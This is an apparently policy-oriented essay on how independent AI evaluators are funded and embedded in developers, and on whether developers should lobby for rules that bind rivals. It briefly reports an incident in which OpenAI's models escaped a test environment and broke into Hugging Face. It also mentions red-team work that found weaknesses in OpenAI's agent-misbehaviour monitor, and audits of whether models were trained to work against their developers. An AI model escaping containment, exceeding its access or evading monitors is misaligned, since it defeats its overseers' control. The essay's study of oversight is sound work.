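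The friendships could also bias METR in ways that its funding rules cannot prevent. People who share an office and a set of worries may all overlook the same problem, or all exaggerate it. An evaluator can reduce this risk by publishing enough data for people outside its social circle to check its conclusions, but this again depends on what the developer lets it publish. When Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their internal models for a joint study of risks, each company received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence was published, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

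### Evaluators inside the companies

In an essay of September 2026, Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised to match the pledge. Evaluators usually receive a finished model shortly before its release, but these "embedded" evaluators can follow a model during training, read internal records and ask staff what went wrong.

Anthropic decided to pay its first embedded partner, Accenture, directly because it considered the work important and urgent. It acknowledged that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation and said the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". METR and other nonprofits planned to use their own funds.

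On 29 September, President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. The companies promised, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. CNBC noted that the discussion left open who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would have and whom they would report to. A company could therefore probably keep this promise by hiring a consultancy for a short review and choosing which findings to release.

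The clause at least applies to xAI and Meta, which have published far less safety work than Anthropic or OpenAI. If outsiders begin to examine either company in depth, the accord will have achieved something that two rivals could not achieve by making promises to each other.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. A spokesperson said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three had worked closely on METR's investigation of an incident that summer, in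 which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The public cannot judge between these accounts without knowing what information the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to control sensitive material, since an employee who gave an evaluator the details of a security weakness could accidentally endanger people. But the dismissals could harm scrutiny even if OpenAI was within its rights. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. Evaluators who work in a company's offices can still learn little if its employees think that talking to evaluators is dangerous.

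#### What Anthropic and OpenAI allowed

Two weeks after the accord, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work inside the company. Anthropic argues that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also building three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact some details and they may publicly challenge the redactions. Those at the highest level also get access similar to an employee's. In October, METR was the only evaluator at that level.

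SecureBio is at the lowest level. It was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. This creates an uncomfortable incentive, whether or not Anthropic intends it, because SecureBio's chance of moving up depends on a decision Anthropic will make after reading what SecureBio writes.

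OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had sued OpenAI the same week over what the state called a loss of control of its systems, and that OpenAI linked the pilot to its commitments under the accord. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

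| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves staff in advance, and may have to confirm what they say before Apollo can publish it |
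| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material but not of findings for being unfavourable |

Apollo has the demanding job of checking four claims, including that OpenAI's training did not encourage its models to work against their developers and that the company would notice if a model reasoned about doing so. The other three evaluators have narrower jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but OpenAI acknowledged that this covers less than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its work is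 closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

The assessors still have less access than an employee would. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026, a copy of an NPR story). Thezvi adds that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. The dismissed researchers see the pilot as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI answers that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

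Altman's promise had been the clearest sign of one developer directly following another, and OpenAI has so far fulfilled only part of it. Still, four outside teams are now examining systems that no outsider had a duty or a right to see a year earlier. The pilot will be easier to judge once Apollo publishes its two reports and readers can see how much OpenAI removed.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR has limits too. Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants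 independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Bank inspectors can also use the law if a bank refuses to cooperate, whereas METR's only recourse is to tell the public.

According to METR's *Updates*, the nonprofit published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. Between those dates, it released the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, attacked the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents and found several new weaknesses. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, so its donors, in effect, paid for security work on the systems of two of the world's richest startups.

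### Four ways to pay

The strongest reason for developers to pay evaluators is that donors could then spend the same funds on people who have no rich company to help them. A company that creates a danger should also bear the cost of checking it. The problem is how developers can pay evaluators without gaining any influence over the results.

| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who can cut off the money | Main weakness |
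|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fees | The developer | The developer | Honesty can cost the evaluator its next contract |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Members, by leaving | Members may all prefer gentle evaluators |
| Levy set by a regulator | The regulator, or an evaluator it licenses | Lawmakers | Needs a law, and a regulator that knows the field |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator picks its own subjects | Donors | Unpredictable, and donors have views of their own |

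Paying evaluators directly is quick and requires nobody else's consent, which is why Anthropic could engage Accenture within weeks. Direct fees suit technical work with a clear answer, such as testing whether a filter blocks a list of dangerous requests, because another team can repeat the test. They are least suitable for the most important judgement, whether a company's safety case is sound.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to which each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that a leading company would contribute $10–50 million, close to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and the fund rather than the companies would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate after a set period, so that none came to depend on one company. METR (2025) estimated that each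 of its three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, so a $10 million contribution would pay for two of them.

The fund would remove most of the $3 million penalty in the earlier example, since the offended developer could no longer cancel the next contract by itself. But if five member companies had equal votes on the fund's board, all five might prefer evaluators who were slow to criticise anyone. A nonprofit whose board included people from outside the industry would be a better safeguard than a voting rule. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund, but xAI was not on the forum's list of members, so the fund might examine the companies that need it least.

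A levy would close that gap, because every developer would have to pay, but it protects evaluators only if developers cannot choose who collects it. Banking has a similar system. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, is funded mostly by fees it charges them, and no bank can dismiss its examiners over a bad report. But in 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to another federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, by changing the type of licence it held. That office also relied on fees and had a reputation for lighter supervision. Congress later abolished it.

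The nonprofit Fathom proposes a smaller change than a levy, in which the government would license private evaluators and check that they were competent and independent. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, thinks that without such oversight evaluators could become dependent on the big laboratories for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". But if developers could still choose and pay their own licensed evaluators, the scheme would resemble Gujarat's old system, in which officially approved auditors mostly reported what the factories wanted.

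Evaluators funded by philanthropy don't depend on the companies for money, but they do depend on donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million that the nonprofit, which studies trends in AI and builds tests for models, received from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, compared with $8.5 million in April 2025. A nonprofit that grows quickly on one donor's money would find it hard to lose that donor. This dependence is more likely to bias which dangers an evaluator studies than to make it favor a particular company.

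Developers should therefore pay for their own scrutiny, but through a fund or levy that they do not control. Until one exists, the least bad arrangement is for donors to support the evaluators who judge whether a company is safe, and for developers to pay directly for narrower testing if the contract guarantees publication. Of the four arrangements, only a levy backed by law would give evaluators a right of access, which has mattered more to METR than money.

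### Paying for the scrutiny of rivals

Developer A's spending on evaluations of its own models is mostly a cost of selling them. It counts toward A's 30 units of safety work only to the extent that it benefits others, such as when the evaluator publishes a method that anyone can use. The shortfall is in the scrutiny that B and C do not arrange. If 10 of C's 30 missing units are independent tests of models that C already sells, A could pay for those tests without C's consent.

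Evaluators can examine a developer's models without its involvement. METR's *Featured Research*, a list of its assessments, includes three from 2025 of DeepSeek and Qwen models, labeled "No company involvement". Both developers publish their models' weights, so METR did not need permission. Outsiders can also test a closed model that is on sale, though they see only its answers. They cannot examine C's unreleased models or internal monitoring, so A's money would buy a shallower examination than the one METR is now conducting at Anthropic.

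The conflict of interest also runs the other way. An evaluator that A pays to examine C has a reason to find faults, since bad news about C could bring A customers. C would call the report an attack by a competitor, and might be right. Anthropic's launch of Petri showed how easily a useful test can double as an advertisement. Money from A would be acceptable on conditions like these:

1. A commits the money for several years, and cannot withdraw it because of a finding.
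2. Someone other than A chooses the evaluators and the models they test.
3. The evaluators run the same tests on A's models and publish both sets of results.
4. A learns the results no earlier than the public does, while C gets time to repair dangerous faults first.
5. The evaluators disclose A's contribution and keep it to a small part of their income.

The fifth condition is easy to check with numbers. If A supplies $2 million of an evaluator's $20 million budget, losing A would force the evaluator to shrink by a tenth. If A supplies $12 million, losing A might close it. METR's old limit of just under half would have been too high for a single developer, but it applied to gifts from many individual employees, who were unlikely to withdraw them all at once.

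METR would refuse A's money on any terms, so A would have to give to a pooled fund, a government programme or an evaluator with looser rules. A could still help METR by giving it early access to models or by agreeing not to recruit its researchers while they are examining A. OpenAI's rules for its pilot include a section on such "cool off periods".

A shortage of evaluators may limit what A can achieve by paying them. METR employs fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Barnes has described hiring as the main constraint on its work, because it must compete with AI companies for the same researchers. If A offers evaluators more money, it may raise their pay without increasing the number of examinations. The six METR employees inside Anthropic are more than a tenth of the organisation, and they cannot examine xAI while they are there. A developer that asks for more scrutiny of itself may therefore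 leave fewer evaluators for the companies that need scrutiny more. A could avoid this by paying to train new evaluators, who could then examine any developer.

Scrutiny has one advantage over the other safety work that A could fund. A published method may lead B to do less research of its own, but a public report of the faults in B's model gives B a new reason to work on them. B might still cut its own testing and wait for the free report, but it would have to pay for the repairs, which nobody else can make, and customers and regulators would know what needed repairing.

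## Whether to lobby for rules that bind rivals

Developer A can do some of the work that B and C neglect by publishing a method or paying for a test, or it can lobby for a common rule that would make them do the work themselves. In the 90-unit example, a law that required 30 units from each developer would produce all 90, and A would supply no more than its share. Caney treats changing the incentives as a separate response from taking on other people's duties. If a rule works, it protects the people at risk and divides the burden fairly, while taking on rivals' duties only protects the people at risk.

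### Owen on enforcement

Owen writes that he, Hoesch and Miller all think the best arrangement for refugees is an effective global scheme in which nearly every state does its fair share, and that every state has a duty of justice to support building one. They disagree about what a state owes while no such scheme exists, including whether it must take up the slack left by others. If the same holds for developers, the fair-share view does not excuse A from lobbying. A could stop at 30 units of safety work and still have a duty to support a rule that binds B and C.

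A lack of enforcement can also increase what those who comply owe. In Owen's lifeguard example, the lifeguards who stay must make extra rescues because their own neighbourhood chose not to penalise those who leave. But developers do not make the law. Owen concedes that his case for forcing states to exceed their fair share is in doubt if states are not a community that can choose its own penalties. Developers have even less control over penalties than states do, since a legislature can overrule all of them at once. They can influence the legislature, though, and what they owe may depend on how they use that influence.

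Owen's argument applies most strongly to a developer that worked to prevent penalties. Suppose A instead campaigned for a bill that would have made B and C supply their missing units, and the bill failed. A is then like a neighbour who voted for penalties and lost. Owen's argument gives A little reason to do more, because A did what it could to prevent the shortage. Stemplowska's argument still applies, because the people at risk need help whether or not A campaigned for the bill.

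### What a rule solves and where it fails

A common rule could end both the unfairness and the free-riding. A would no longer do its rivals' share of the safety work, and B could not cut back from its 10 units when A did more, because the law would require 30 from B regardless. Likewise, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all three.

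The campaign for the rule is a safety good, however, and B can leave it to A. B and C also have reason to oppose the rule. Suppose A accepts the slack-taking view and would supply 60 units a year without the rule, at $1 million each. The rule would save A $30 million a year, and cost B $20 million and C $30 million. A campaign that raised the rule's chance of passing by 10 percentage points would be worth $3 million a year to A, but cancelling its effect would be worth $5 million a year to B and C together. The people at risk have no lobbying budget, though they would gain 20 units of work a year, since the total would rise from 70 to 90.

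Such a law may never take effect. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, supported the bill, although xAI now has one of the weakest records on shared safety work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

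A law may also fail to reach some rivals. If C is a foreign company beyond the legislature's power, a rule that binds only A and B produces 60 units. B then has the complaint that A used to have, and both can argue that the rule helps C take their customers. A can lobby for an international agreement, but that takes longer, and one unwilling government can block it.

Even if a law passes after a two-year campaign, 100 units go undone in the meantime unless A supplies some of them. On the slack-taking view, A should therefore not treat lobbying as a substitute for the extra work, though it may count what it gives up for the campaign towards the limit on its sacrifice.

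### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires much less than the law in the example. Its main duties fall on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

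SB 53 does not set a minimum amount of testing or research. If C's framework promises little, C can obey the law by doing little. If C promises a lot and then ignores its own framework, it could be fined. The law therefore makes voluntary promises more reliable but does not make rivals do their fair share.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

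Two other California proposals concern the people who check developers. Early versions of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, much as Fathom proposes, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. A developer that did not want the protection could have ignored the scheme. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would accept reports of misconduct. The bill would make audits more trustworthy but would not require C to buy one.

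### Positions and spending

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before Newsom signed it, but said it would prefer a federal law. OpenAI did not endorse the bill and asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's rules by following comparable federal or European arrangements. Both companies welcomed New York's law after Hochul signed it, while calling for national legislation. OpenAI, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had opposed regulation by individual states, arguing that a patchwork of laws would make compliance difficult, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

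Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026. The call fits OpenAI's complaint about the patchwork of state laws and goes further than the voluntary White House Accord it signed later that month. The rules' value for safety would depend on whether they set a minimum that states could exceed or overrode stricter state laws. AI companies have tried and failed to persuade Congress to prohibit state regulation, according to Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026).

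Companies must also report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. The table shows what three developers spent in 2026, in millions of dollars. The first-quarter figures come from *$653 Million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* (2026) by Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that criticises the industry. The later figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* (2026), Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

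| Company | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Meta spent about $19 million on lobbying in nine months, more than three times as much as Anthropic, but it also lobbies about social networks and advertising. OpenAI spent about $3.8 million in total, half of what it gave to the UK's Alignment Project. All these sums are tiny compared with the companies' revenue.

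Lobbying totals do not show what a company lobbied for. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a bill's appearance in a filing does not show whether the company supported or opposed its provisions. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists AI oversight and standards, but also energy infrastructure, health care, export controls and military procurement. On procurement, Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon over Anthropic's limits on how customers may use its models.

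Anthropic had another urgent reason to lobby that quarter. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, and its models went offline while it negotiated, according to Axios. Some of the record $2 million in spending that followed may have gone towards protecting its own sales, so it would be a mistake to count it all as safety work.

OpenAI's lobbying in the third quarter covered cybersecurity evaluations, frameworks for safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors, according to Infobae. The antitrust protection could remove an obstacle to joint safety work but, depending on what it covers, could also help companies cooperate in ways that harm customers.

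#### Money for elections

Developers and their executives have funded election campaigning on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a group that favours light regulation, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman gave personally, so his donation is not formally OpenAI's. The group campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

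POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He exaggerates, as Anthropic's donation shows, but the imbalance is real. Tech Oversight counted more than $190 million in tech industry contributions to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, for the 2026 midterms.

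Anthropic also has a smaller committee, AnthroPAC, which gives to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily, up to the legal limit of $5,000 each per year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Such a committee may gain the company access to legislators, though voters may learn little from it about which rules the company wants.

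OpenAI has sponsored a political committee of its own, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. OpenAI (2026) named the committee in a California filing, and the committee's full name lists OpenAI as a sponsor. Protecting children is a safety aim, but a rule about children's use of chatbots would do little to make rivals test for catastrophic risks.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Aidan Gomez of Cohere makes a similar charge against the leading laboratories.

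The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound. Suppose complying with a law costs every company $5 million a year. That is 0.025% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 5% for one that earns $100 million. A large developer could gain more than it spends on compliance if the law drove small competitors out of business.

SB 53 is a poor example of this, because companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt from its main duties, an exemption Amodei cited in answer to Sacks. For a company at that threshold, a $5 million cost would be 1% of revenue, which would be a burden but probably not enough to put it out of business. However, the exemption also means that DeepSeek or Mistral could release a dangerous model while earning too little for the main duties to apply.

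Another accusation against OpenAI is that it seeks weak rules to avoid strong ones. A critic quoted in Revolving Door Project (2026) describes one of OpenAI's policy proposals as reputation management that "preempts and shapes regulation". The best evidence is that OpenAI opposed state rules and backed a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary framework. OpenAI can reply that it has since called for mandatory rules, which would be inconsistent with simply wanting to avoid regulation. The reply will be stronger if OpenAI backs a specific bill that carries real penalties.

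Nvidia's record suggests how much a company might gain from lobbying. The American government had blocked sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, which cost the company an estimated $50 billion in revenue. According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, Nvidia raised its annual lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million, and its chief executive met President Trump several times. Trump relaxed the ban in July 2025 and lifted it in December. Lobbying may not have caused the change, since the administration had its own trade aims. But a possible gain of that size would justify spending far more on lobbying than Nvidia did.

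### Telling safety from advantage

Whether a rule costs its sponsor most is a poor test of honest lobbying, because only careless developers could pass it. A law requiring 30 units of safety work from everyone would cost A nothing extra, because A already does that much, while B would pay $20 million and C $30 million.

A better test is whether each company's costs under the rule match the safety work it neglected. In the example they do, since each rival pays for exactly the work it left undone. Suppose A's bill instead made every developer buy tests from a company that A partly owned. B would pay for the tests even if it already ran better ones, and some of its money would go to A. A rule that charges companies for something other than their neglect is a warning sign, even if A's stated reason is safety.

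Another test is whether a developer supports duties that go beyond what it already does. Anthropic had already published a safety framework when it endorsed SB 53, so the endorsement committed it to little new work. Support for compulsory outside audits that let evaluators publish unwelcome findings would be better evidence, because Anthropic still requires its lower-tier evaluators to get approval before they publish.

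Some measures are harder to judge. Anthropic's filing includes export controls on chips and "distillation", meaning training one model on another's answers. Export controls could slow developers that ignore safety, and limits on distillation could stop them from copying abilities without safeguards. Both would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, and neither would require much new safety work from Anthropic. Someone who shares Anthropic's fears could sincerely support both measures, but Anthropic's support for them cannot show that it puts safety ahead of its own interests.

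A could make its motives easier to check by publishing its position on each bill and every amendment it proposes. Legislators could then see whether A asked for a higher penalty or for an exemption that fits its business. Federal lobbying filings don't require either disclosure. A company with selfish motives may still support a good law, so the text of the bill matters more than the motive. But legislators with little time often rely on companies to explain what the text would do.

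### A dollar of lobbying or a dollar of research

Suppose A has $5 million and can buy five units of research or pay for a campaign. The campaign does as much good only if it raises the chance of a rule enough to produce five extra units on average. The table shows how large that increase must be, using invented figures for what B and C would do under different rules.

| What the rule would achieve | Extra units in total | Increase in chance needed |
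|---|---|---|
| Rivals supply all 50 missing units a year for ten years | 500 | 1 percentage point |
| Rivals supply half of them for ten years | 250 | 2 points |
| The full rule arrives two years earlier than it would have anyway | 100 | 5 points |
| Rivals publish plans and do two more units a year for ten years | 20 | 25 points |

The comparison depends heavily on what the rule requires. A campaign for a strong law could beat research even if it would probably fail, while a campaign for a law that requires only publication might be a poor use of money even if it had a good chance of success. The table omits crowding out, which would make research less valuable, and the chance that rivals adopt a published method, which would make research more valuable.

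Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much spending $5 million on lobbying changes the chance that an AI law passes. The industry failed to get Congress to block state regulation, which shows that heavy spending can fail. A also competes with many other lobbyists. Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, about 13 times the amount that the AI Safety Fund announced at its launch. POGO reports that Congress has at least 99 AI bills before it, so A could easily spend its money on one that never comes to a vote.

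A's most useful contribution may cost very little. Opponents of a testing requirement often claim that it would delay every product by months. A developer that already runs the tests can show legislators records of how long they take. No lobbying firm could do this without such a developer's help, and A could do it while also funding research. The records would be most persuasive if an outside evaluator had checked them, since legislators have reason to doubt a company that would benefit from the rule.
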